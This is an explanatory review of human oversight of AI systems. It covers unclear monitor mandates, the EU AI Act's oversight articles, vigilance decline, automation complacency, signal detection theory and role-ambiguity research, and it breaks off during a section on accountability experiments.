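# Unclear mandates for human monitors of AI systems and the decline of their vigilance

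## What a human monitor of an AI system is asked to do

A human monitor's job is to watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Companies and public agencies use monitors for self-driving cars, hiring software, programs that read medical scans, and software agents that act on a user's computer. Researchers have studied the same job in aviation and nuclear power for decades. A monitor's performance depends partly on how long anyone can keep watching when little happens, and partly on what the employer has told the monitor about the job.

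Advisers in Poland's public employment offices had this role between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm used data such as age, education and work history to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a job seeker's category. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions), they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The software also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the job seeker.

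The adviser's job was to monitor and to intervene. Monitoring meant reading the category and comparing it with what she knew of the job seeker, and intervening meant changing it. An adviser could fail to monitor by approving a wrong category without reading it, or fail to intervene by noticing the mistake and leaving it uncorrected.

### Authority, threshold and tools

A monitor's mandate is what the monitor has been told about their authority (what they may do), threshold (when they should do it) and tools (what they can see and use). Employers can leave any of these unspecified. A hospital may tell a radiologist to supervise a scan-reading program without telling her whether she may switch it off for the rest of the shift. A test driver may know that he can brake, but not how odd the car's behavior has to look before he should. A reviewer checking whether software was right to flag a message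 may not have been told whether she can open the rest of the conversation. The monitors in the Polish offices had no threshold, poor tools, and formal authority that some managers took away in practice.

Such gaps can damage a monitor's attention to faults, their willingness to intervene once they notice one, and the quality of the intervention, meaning whether they choose the right action and take it in time. Damage to one of these can also weaken the others. For example, an adviser who expects her manager to reverse every override has little reason to keep reading files closely.

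### Four ways to fail at watching

People become less likely to detect rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A person who would catch a fault in the first few minutes of a shift may miss the same fault an hour later. Laboratory researchers have measured this decline in many versions of the monitoring task.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. A complacent monitor may be wide awake but busy with something that seems more useful.

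Automation bias means accepting a system's output instead of checking it or judging for oneself. It can affect people even when they are looking directly at the evidence. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

Role ambiguity is a worker's lack of clear information about duties, authority and how the employer judges performance. Unlike the other three, it is a fault in the job rather than in how the monitor watches, so even an alert, skeptical monitor can suffer from it. Experiments can test whether it makes monitors perform worse, and by how much.

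Long, unbroken watching and an unclear mandate can both make a monitor miss things, but they need different remedies. A guard ordered to watch a screen for eight hours without a break will miss things even though the order is clear. A better-written mandate would not help him, though it might help a guard who stopped looking because he never knew what to look for.

### A framework for the job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the job. It was written by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers who met at a German research seminar in 2025. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a user who happens to spot an error doesn't count as an overseer. An organization has to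 name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Their work is judged by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, anyone who uses it and the organization around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer, along with their own technology and organization. In the group's hospital example, the task is to find bleeding in head scans. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, and radiologists or emergency doctors make the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer looks for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. One person can work in both layers, as a radiologist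 does when she uses the tool for a diagnosis and also catches its mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight by time scale. Real-time overseers correct single outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers study results across many cases and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. All three repeatedly monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and each can pass a problem to another. The job seekers' advisers were real-time overseers, so an adviser looking at a single file could hardly have seen it if the algorithm misjudged a whole group.

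For monitoring to succeed, the framework sets three preconditions:

- **Information availability:** the relevant cues must reach the monitor, and early enough to be of use.
- **Information detection:** the monitor must be able to notice those cues, which a bad interface, too little time or poor training can prevent.
- **Information interpretation:** the monitor must read the cues correctly, for which clear standards of problematic behavior help.

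Intervention depends on oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Oversight capability covers the monitor's authority, skill, willingness, accurate understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Intervention feasibility means that an action is available and, in the circumstances, worth the effort, delay, money and risk of harm from a wrong intervention.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to act on. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person tells faults from normal events, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before reporting a fault. An employer that states a threshold for reporting is trying to set the monitor's criterion. Without a stated threshold, each monitor picks their own, and two people in the same office may pick very different ones.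 The framework also counts both authority and willingness as capability. For the study of mandates it is better to keep them apart, since the Polish advisers had authority on paper but their managers gave them reasons not to use it.

The group produced a template for organizations to record who oversees what, which tools and powers the overseers have, which rules guide their decisions, and how they escalate problems. Members of the group filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two officially designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

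The same hiring case shows how easily the form can be completed without a threshold for intervention. The AI system scores recorded job interviews, and it does worse when poor audio or an unfamiliar accent garbles the transcript. A hiring manager gets a warning tool that tracks transcription errors. But under "decision protocols" the form leaves intervention to the overseers' training, duties and discretion, with no error rate at which the manager must set the score aside. Discretion may well be right for hiring, but an organization could complete the form in good faith and still leave its monitor unsure when to intervene. The four trials showed that people can fill in the template and find gaps by doing so, but they did not test whether monitors catch more faults afterwards.

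### What the monitor must have

An earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), argues that a monitor can reliably reduce risk only if she meets four conditions.

Causal power means that the monitor can change the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard a ranking and report the problem. She lacks causal power if the button is broken or if everyone ignores her objections by default. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the risk and how to avert it, even if her knowledge is incomplete. Self-control means that she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the job. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risk. According to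 the paper, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

A clear mandate can help a good deal with two of the conditions, causal power and epistemic access, because authority bears on the first, the threshold on the second, and tools on both. Written instructions cannot fix a lack of self-control, however. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

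A monitor with the power and knowledge to intervene may still lack the intention to do so. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes employees who in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but processed many without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. Their instructions were in effect clear, but they discouraged proper review.

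### Where vague roles come from

A monitor's duties can be unclear partly because of how the machine was designed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Because nobody planned these tasks as a job, the job is hard to describe. She also saw a deeper problem in that the employer installs the machine because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well.

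Sharing the monitoring adds to the confusion. Gaube and colleagues give an example from air traffic control, one of the most heavily regulated industries. Both controllers and their supervisors watch the prediction software, and the form lists unclear responsibilities between them as a way oversight can fail.

Other organizations want a person present mainly to make up for weak software. The providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that doctors would catch its errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. An organization that makes this assumption sees little need to define the doctor's role, because "the doctor will check" seems to cover everything. The assumption also leaves the doctor to take the blame when the check fails.

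### What EU law requires, and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight of AI. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the official text as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with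 a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a modest demand because a person can know about the bias and still have it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following those instructions may create certain risks. They remain free to organize their own resources and activities when they put the provider's measures into practice.

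Of the three parts of a mandate, the Act covers tools most fully, authority to some extent, and the threshold for intervening hardly at all. A monitor must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but neither article specifies which situations call for it. The duty to suspend comes closest to setting a threshold, but it falls on the deployer as an organization, not on the monitor. The articles also don't limit how many systems one person may watch, or for how long. The Act provides something like a procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for some police and border work.

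There is a fair case for leaving the threshold to the provider and deployer, since no single threshold could suit both an exam-scoring program and a surgical device. The provider knows the system's weak points, and the deployer knows the workplace. The arrangement works if one of them writes the rule down, rather than each assuming that the other has.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already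 on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Only one of the standards, on quality management, has been published, in October 2026, and the rest are in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

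In its 2025 critique, which it says is not a legal interpretation, the EDPS challenges common assumptions about oversight. Three of them closely match the parts of a mandate. They are that operators know what to do, that they have the authority to decide, and that they have workable means of overriding the system. The EDPS reports that many organizations give no clear protocol for intervention, leaving operators unsure whether they may challenge an output. On authority, it notes that an operator may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. These points are plausible, and the Polish case fits all three. But the briefing's cases are illustrations, and most have several causes. The advisers were overworked and undertrained as well as badly instructed, so their case cannot show how much harm the missing guidelines did alone.

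Article 14 says oversight should aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but several different jobs fit that aim. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Taking over requires readiness, while catching errors requires a standard for what counts as an error. The EDPS adds that the employer should tell the monitor which mistakes matter most. For a bank, that may be blocking honest customers, whereas in breast cancer screening it is usually missing a tumor. Without that information, a monitor has no sensible way to choose a threshold. A law that requires a human monitor without defining the job can also make matters worse. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, warn that if people and software are paired carelessly,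 the people can slow the software down while its speed and rigidity keep them from making informed decisions.

How much of this employers have to work out will depend on how strictly regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. Deployers seem to be preparing for the simpler checks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show that a system has a monitor, but finding out whether she catches faults requires testing her with some, as airport security does when it adds fake weapons to X-ray images and records which ones the screeners miss.

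## Laboratory studies of how attention declines on watch

Laboratory research on monitoring began with British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines on long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were extensively trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more and more of the submarines' blips as a patrol went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. The airmen knew what to look for, so a vague mandate is unlikely to have been the main cause, and their case helps show the effect of watching by itself.

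### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar operator's job. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in every hundred. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

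Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 US National Research Council book on tank crews. Participants who took a break recovered fully.

Mackworth also changed what participants knew about the job. He had one group wait for instructions by telephone while they watched. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. Another group had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

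The danger-zone briefing failed, although it came closest in the study to a better mandate by telling people when to be most careful. The effect of the phone call is harder to interpret because the call both encouraged the participants and interrupted them. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count both the call and the break as useful interruptions. They write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

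### How far and how fast detection falls

Later experimenters found the same decline with lights, tones and many other signals, though its size varied a lot. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three early curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

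Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found a small loss in detection that was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced bigger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes, so part of the decline on Mackworth's clock may have had little to do with attention. He also complained that few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, which makes it hard to say how much their detection declined.

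Studies of people at work have found faster declines. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, hospital, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. They accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation.

A monitor's detection rate can hold steady and still be poor. In the 1960s J. A. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 signal sources at once for several hours. Detection declined little or not at all, but it was far from perfect throughout. An employer who compared only the first and last hours of such a shift would not notice this problem.

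### Watching automation that seldom fails

Mackworth's participants did the detecting themselves, whereas the monitor of an AI system often watches a machine that does it, and has other work to do as well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments that recreated this arrangement with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part, and each person worked through four 30-minute sessions.

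An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the multi-task experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centered, pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and supervised four gauges. When a gauge drifted off center, the computer normally detected and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect the drift, the participant had to spot it and press a key within ten seconds. Otherwise, the fault corrected itself and was counted as a miss.

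Every ten-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. For some participants, the computer detected the same number in every block, 14 for half of these participants and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

After about 20 minutes, the groups clearly differed. People whose automation kept changing were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while people with constant automation caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

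The rarity of missed faults doesn't explain the gap. Participants whose computer always caught 9 of 16 faults had seven left to find in every block, and they did no better than those who had two. The researchers attributed this to people forming a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and keeping that view if the device's behavior doesn't change. In the other 1993 experiment, where the gauges were the only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So complacency in this setup occurred only when people had other tasks to do at the same time, although the more watchful group's steering and fuel management were no worse.

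The researchers told all participants that the gauges were automated, so they should focus on steering and fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and deal with anything it missed. Participants knew what a fault looked like and which key to press, but not how much attention to give the gauges. Both groups got the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the difference between them. It may have lowered detection in both, but there is no way to tell because no group was briefed differently.

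The automation was poor by today's standards, but the researchers suspected that complacency could also limit performance when automation is at least 99% reliable. The participants were novices with ten minutes of practice. Professionals might do better, or they might have had longer to form a fixed view of the automation.

### When faults are rare

Parasuraman's participants had at least two faults to catch every ten minutes. A real monitor may go days without one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, as a stand-in for baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image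 in a hundred did. They also decided more quickly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to answering "no". When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their answers, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then showed that people still missed some kinds of rare target, including weapons in X-rayed bags, even when they could correct their answers.

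The best evidence that the effect reaches experts comes from a hospital's breast screening service. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't see it* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the service's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The second reading differed in how often the radiologists could expect to find cancer, and also in its setting.

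In 1969 Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people caught fewer of them but also raised fewer false alarms, because they had become less ready to say "yes".

### Missing a fault and declining to report it

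Detection rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor has stopped seeing the faults or sees something odd and lets it pass. *Beyond detection rate* makes this criticism of much of the vigilance literature. Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell the two cases apart by also counting false alarms.

The theory assumes that every event gives the monitor some amount of evidence of a fault. Faults give more on average than normal events do, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is the point at which the monitor starts to report, measured from halfway between them. If H is the hit rate (the share of faults reported) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of normal events reported as faults), then:

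d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

Suppose a monitor starts a shift with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Her sensitivity, d', is 2.56, and her response bias, c, is 0, which means she is biased neither toward nor against reporting a fault. Two hours later, her hit rate is 0.70 and her false-alarm rate is 0.03. Her miss rate has tripled, but d' has fallen only to about 2.41, while c has risen to about 0.68. She can still tell faults from normal events almost as well as before. She misses more faults mostly because she has become more reluctant to report them.

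If her false alarm rate had stayed at 0.10 while her hit rate fell to 0.70, d' would have dropped to about 1.81. That would have been a real loss of sensitivity, but her supervisor would have seen the same number of missed faults.

### Why a monitor needs to know the threshold

The theory also gives the best place for the criterion. Let p be the share of events that are faults, and suppose that correct responses bring no gain or loss. Given the evidence she sees, the monitor's expected loss from staying silent is the loss from a miss times the probability that the event is a fault, and her expected loss from reporting is the loss from a false alarm times the probability that it isn't. She should report when silence has the higher expected loss.

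By Bayes' rule, that happens when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a fault than from a normal event. The ratio of those two likelihoods has to exceed:

[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

On Mackworth's clock, p was 0.01. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 99, and the monitor should report a fault only when the evidence is more than 99 times as likely with a fault as without one. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the ratio is 0.99, and she should report a fault when the evidence is even slightly more likely with one than without.

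The two policies lead to very different results if the monitor has the d' of 2.56 from the earlier example and watches 10,000 events, 100 of them faults. With a ratio of 99, she catches about 30 faults and raises about 10 false alarms, while with a ratio of 0.99 she catches about 90 faults and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Each result is the best possible for someone with her ability to tell faults from normal events, given how much misses and false alarms matter under that policy. A manager who saw only the 70 faults missed under the first policy might send her for training she didn't need.

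A monitor who doesn't know how serious each kind of mistake is can't set the criterion correctly, however alert she is. This is inferred from the theory, not shown by experiment. It is the strongest argument for stating the threshold in a mandate, or at least for following the EDPS's advice to tell monitors which mistakes matter most. Without that guidance, she will probably judge by the consequences she can see. A false alarm annoys a colleague straight away, while a missed fault may never come to light, so her own experience is likely to make her less willing to raise an alarm.

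Teichner thought the theory was entirely unsuited to vigilance. It assumes that people know exactly how often signals occur, and he doubted, probably rightly, that his colleagues' participants knew this. The formula is therefore doubtful as a description of what people do, but it still shows what they would need to know, including the fault rate and the costs.

### Rival explanations of the decline

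Psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about which part of performance gives way during a watch, and why.

One theory holds that monitoring is hard work that drains a limited supply of mental resources. The National Research Council chapter has evidence that the work is hard, since people on watch rate their mental workload higher than people doing mental arithmetic do, and their stress hormones rise. The theory predicts a loss of sensitivity, especially when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In a 1979 experiment with tones, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when people had to compare each tone with a remembered loudness and the tones came 30 times a minute rather than 15. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, with an average effect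 size of 0.73.

Sharpe and colleagues argue that attention may have a biological limit that motivation can raise only modestly. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline without removing it, and even experienced meditators show it. They admit that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The sharp recovery after Mackworth's phone call is also hard to explain with any theory of exhaustion, since a short message is unlikely to have restored a depleted mental resource.

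The underload explanation is nearly the reverse: the job demands too little, so attention shrinks to match and the mind wanders. Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of driving. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, 2023) recorded the brain activity of 23 people as each took three 17-minute rides on a German test track. In one ride, they drove. In another, they were told to supervise the automation constantly and step in if it failed. In the third, they were told that the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take over. Workload was lowest in the third ride, and people were sleepier in it than when they drove.

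The workload of constant supervision was not measurably different from that of driving. So the instructions may have caused part of the difference, as people who expected a warning could let their attention lapse. But the study measured workload and sleepiness, and didn't test whether anyone missed a fault. It was also too short to show how constant supervision affects people after an hour or two.

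If boredom causes the decline, giving people something to do should help. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, tested an AI voice agent that talked to drivers for two minutes near the end of a monotonous 50-minute automated drive, asking what they could see around them. Of the 40 participants, 25 had the conversation during the drive and 15 did not. The researchers concluded from sleepiness ratings, video and interviews that the conversation helped people stay alert. They also describe an earlier simulator study in which drivers were 39% more likely to take over successfully when a voice agent spoke every three minutes.

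A third explanation is that people mainly become more cautious about reporting signals. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments and found that a stricter criterion for reporting almost always accounted for part of the decline and often for all of it. Angus Craig suggested the following year that the criterion tightens because watchers start out expecting too many signals, then cut back their reports until these roughly match the number of signals that occur. His reanalysis of 30 studies supported the idea. If he is right, part of the decline comes from people learning how often signals occur. Experimenters may have encouraged the initial overestimate, because, as Teichner noted, they generally gave people a short practice session with far more signals than the real watch contained.

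The argument resumed in 2016, when David Thomson and colleagues pointed out that people in modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it can't fall further, so a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer hits, and the sensitivity formula wrongly registers a loss. To test this, they asked people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group they added words for other animals, which led to more false alarms. When they analyzed only the responses to the targets and these added words, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall. Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson's group had ignored much contrary evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They accept the warning about false alarms but don't think it justifies rejecting sensitivity loss across all tasks.

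The fourth possibility is that people sometimes stop watching altogether, because they have looked away, dozed off or started thinking about something else. During such a lapse a monitor reports neither faults nor false alarms, which looks like a mix of a stricter criterion and poorer sensitivity in the usual formulas. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani distinguished lapses from these other changes by varying how strong the signals were. Poor sensitivity mainly makes people miss faint signals, so someone who misses even the most obvious one has probably lapsed. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Another team applied the same method to a large existing data set in 2022 and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses.

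Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single theory will explain everything and that several causes often operate at once. A mandate that tells monitors the consequences of errors and the likely fault rate could correct a threshold for reporting faults that has drifted too far. But it won't stop lapses of attention, because a monitor whose mind has wandered isn't applying any threshold.

### Breaks, feedback and inserted test targets

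Breaks have the longest record of success, and they can be short. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. A later study found that soldiers became slower to spot targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty, and it recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. According to Sharpe and colleagues, there are still no agreed standards, based on vigilance research, for how long anyone should monitor without a break.

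Adding a second monitor improves detection less reliably. The National Research Council chapter lists several experiments in which teams detected more than individuals, others in which they did no better, and one in which they did worse.

In Mackworth's experiments, telling people how they were doing also reduced or eliminated the decline. Training with feedback has helped in later studies too. Feedback is harder to give at work, because a supervisor usually has no record of the faults that nobody noticed, while an experimenter knows when the pointer skipped.

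Inserting test targets gives monitors feedback and also makes targets less rare. Airport security, for example, adds fake weapons to X-ray images, a practice known as threat image projection. If the screener flags one, she sees a message saying it was a test, and if she lets one through, she learns that she missed it.

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to adopt a better criterion for rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a good criterion through periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. This fits older findings in the National Research Council chapter that people who train with frequent signals detect more, even when signals later become scarce.

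How many tests an employer inserts depends on their purpose. Evans and her colleagues added cancers slowly to avoid changing the radiologists' expectations, which made the cases a fair measure of performance but no help in improving it. Tests meant to change a monitor's behavior have to come often enough to change what she expects, and they have to resemble real faults. Weapons have fairly stable shapes, but an AI system may fail in ways nobody has seen, so a monitor who practices on last year's errors could become very good at finding those and still miss new ones.

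Training can help more when the targets are consistent. In 1981 Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and found no decline over the watch. This is encouraging for baggage screeners, but probably less so for people watching software whose mistakes keep changing.

An employer who uses test targets should record false alarms as well as misses, because two screeners can miss the same share of targets for different reasons. If each misses 30% of the test weapons, one may be unable to pick them out, while the other may flag a bag only when she is certain. Better images or more practice might help the first, but the second may only need to hear that her employer would rather search a few hundred harmless suitcases than let one gun through.

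## Experiments on unclear duties, accountability and instructions

Psychologists studied workers who didn't know what their job was long before companies had people monitor AI systems. *Organizational Stress* (1964), by Robert Kahn and colleagues, examined both role ambiguity and role conflict. *Role Stress*, QIC-WD's summary of research on the subject, describes role conflict as nearly the reverse of ambiguity, because the worker has too much information and it is contradictory. Australia's Robodebt staff faced something closer to role conflict, since their job was to check debt notices but their targets rewarded them for hurrying.

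### Role ambiguity and job performance

John Rizzo, Robert House and Sidney Lirtzman published the standard questionnaire on role conflict and role ambiguity in 1970. It has 14 items, six of them on ambiguity. In McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a shortened classroom version, workers rate statements such as "I feel certain about how much authority I have" on a seven-point scale from very false to very true. Other statements concern their responsibilities, their use of time and how their employer will evaluate them. The shortened version covers authority but has no item on when to step in or what tools to use, so a safety driver could get an excellent score for clarity without knowing when to brake.

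Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, pooled studies that compared workers' answers about their roles with their job performance. Workers with more ambiguous roles performed worse, with a correlation of −0.21, which corresponds to roughly 4% of the variation in performance. For role conflict, the correlation was only −0.07. The link between ambiguity and performance also varied with job type and with who rated the performance.

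The measured link between role ambiguity and job performance depends heavily on who rates the performance. The earlier analysis, Jackson and Schuler's (1985) *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, found a corrected correlation of −0.37 when workers rated themselves, but only −0.12 when others rated them and −0.10 on objective measures. Workers who are unsure of their role may well rate their own performance poorly whatever they achieve.

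A larger analysis, *A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008), combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees and compared seven sources of stress. Role ambiguity and situational constraints had the two strongest links with poor performance. Situational constraints, such as missing equipment or information, overlap with the "tools" part of a monitor's mandate.

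None of this establishes that unclear roles cause bad work. Most of the studies measured ambiguity and performance at the same time, which, as Jackson and Schuler warn, prevents clear conclusions about cause. Managers may explain more to employees who are already doing well, or a disorganized employer may provide both poor job descriptions and poor training. Workers may also underreport ambiguity, because admitting that you don't know your own job is embarrassing. Luthans and Rosenkrantz (1982), in *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales*, tested 540 employees at five organizations and found that those who cared more about looking good reported somewhat less ambiguity. Their answers about role conflict showed no such bias.

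### Overseers who did the grading again

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* in which they gave twelve people in Germany a vaguely defined oversight job to find out what such work is like. The participants, all psychologists or computer science students with grading experience, had to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The researchers explained that university rules required a person to check whether the grades were valid and to identify possible errors. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer.

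Most of them started grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they soon found slow and frustrating. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the system but "reverted to old habits" because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam. The unclear role led them to check too much, at least at first. Over a longer shift, they would have had to skip most of the answers or rush through all of them.

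When participants tried to be more selective, they looked for different errors. One checked answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students who might fail because of a grading mistake, and had a better time. The two oversaw the same system with nearly opposite ideas of which mistakes mattered, because nobody had told them.

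Workshop participants also described feeling bored, tired or useless, and some felt so responsible for the grades that they would have finished the checking in their free time. Faas and colleagues interpret the participants' motivation using SMART, a model from organizational psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and remains tolerable. The participants could largely choose how to check the tests, but not knowing which decisions were theirs weakened their sense of control. They wanted to see how confident the AI was in each grade so that they could start with the grades that most needed checking.

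They then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would tempt people to regrade everything. For the same reason, one group separated finding errors from fixing them. These ideas are sensible, but the study did not test them. The researchers did not count how many errors people caught, and no comparison group got a clearer description of the job.

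### Answering for the result

An employer can show a monitor what matters by telling her in advance what she will be held accountable for. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this, using a desktop flight simulator much like the one in the complacency studies. Besides steering and watching gauges, students pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced most events and recommended what to do.

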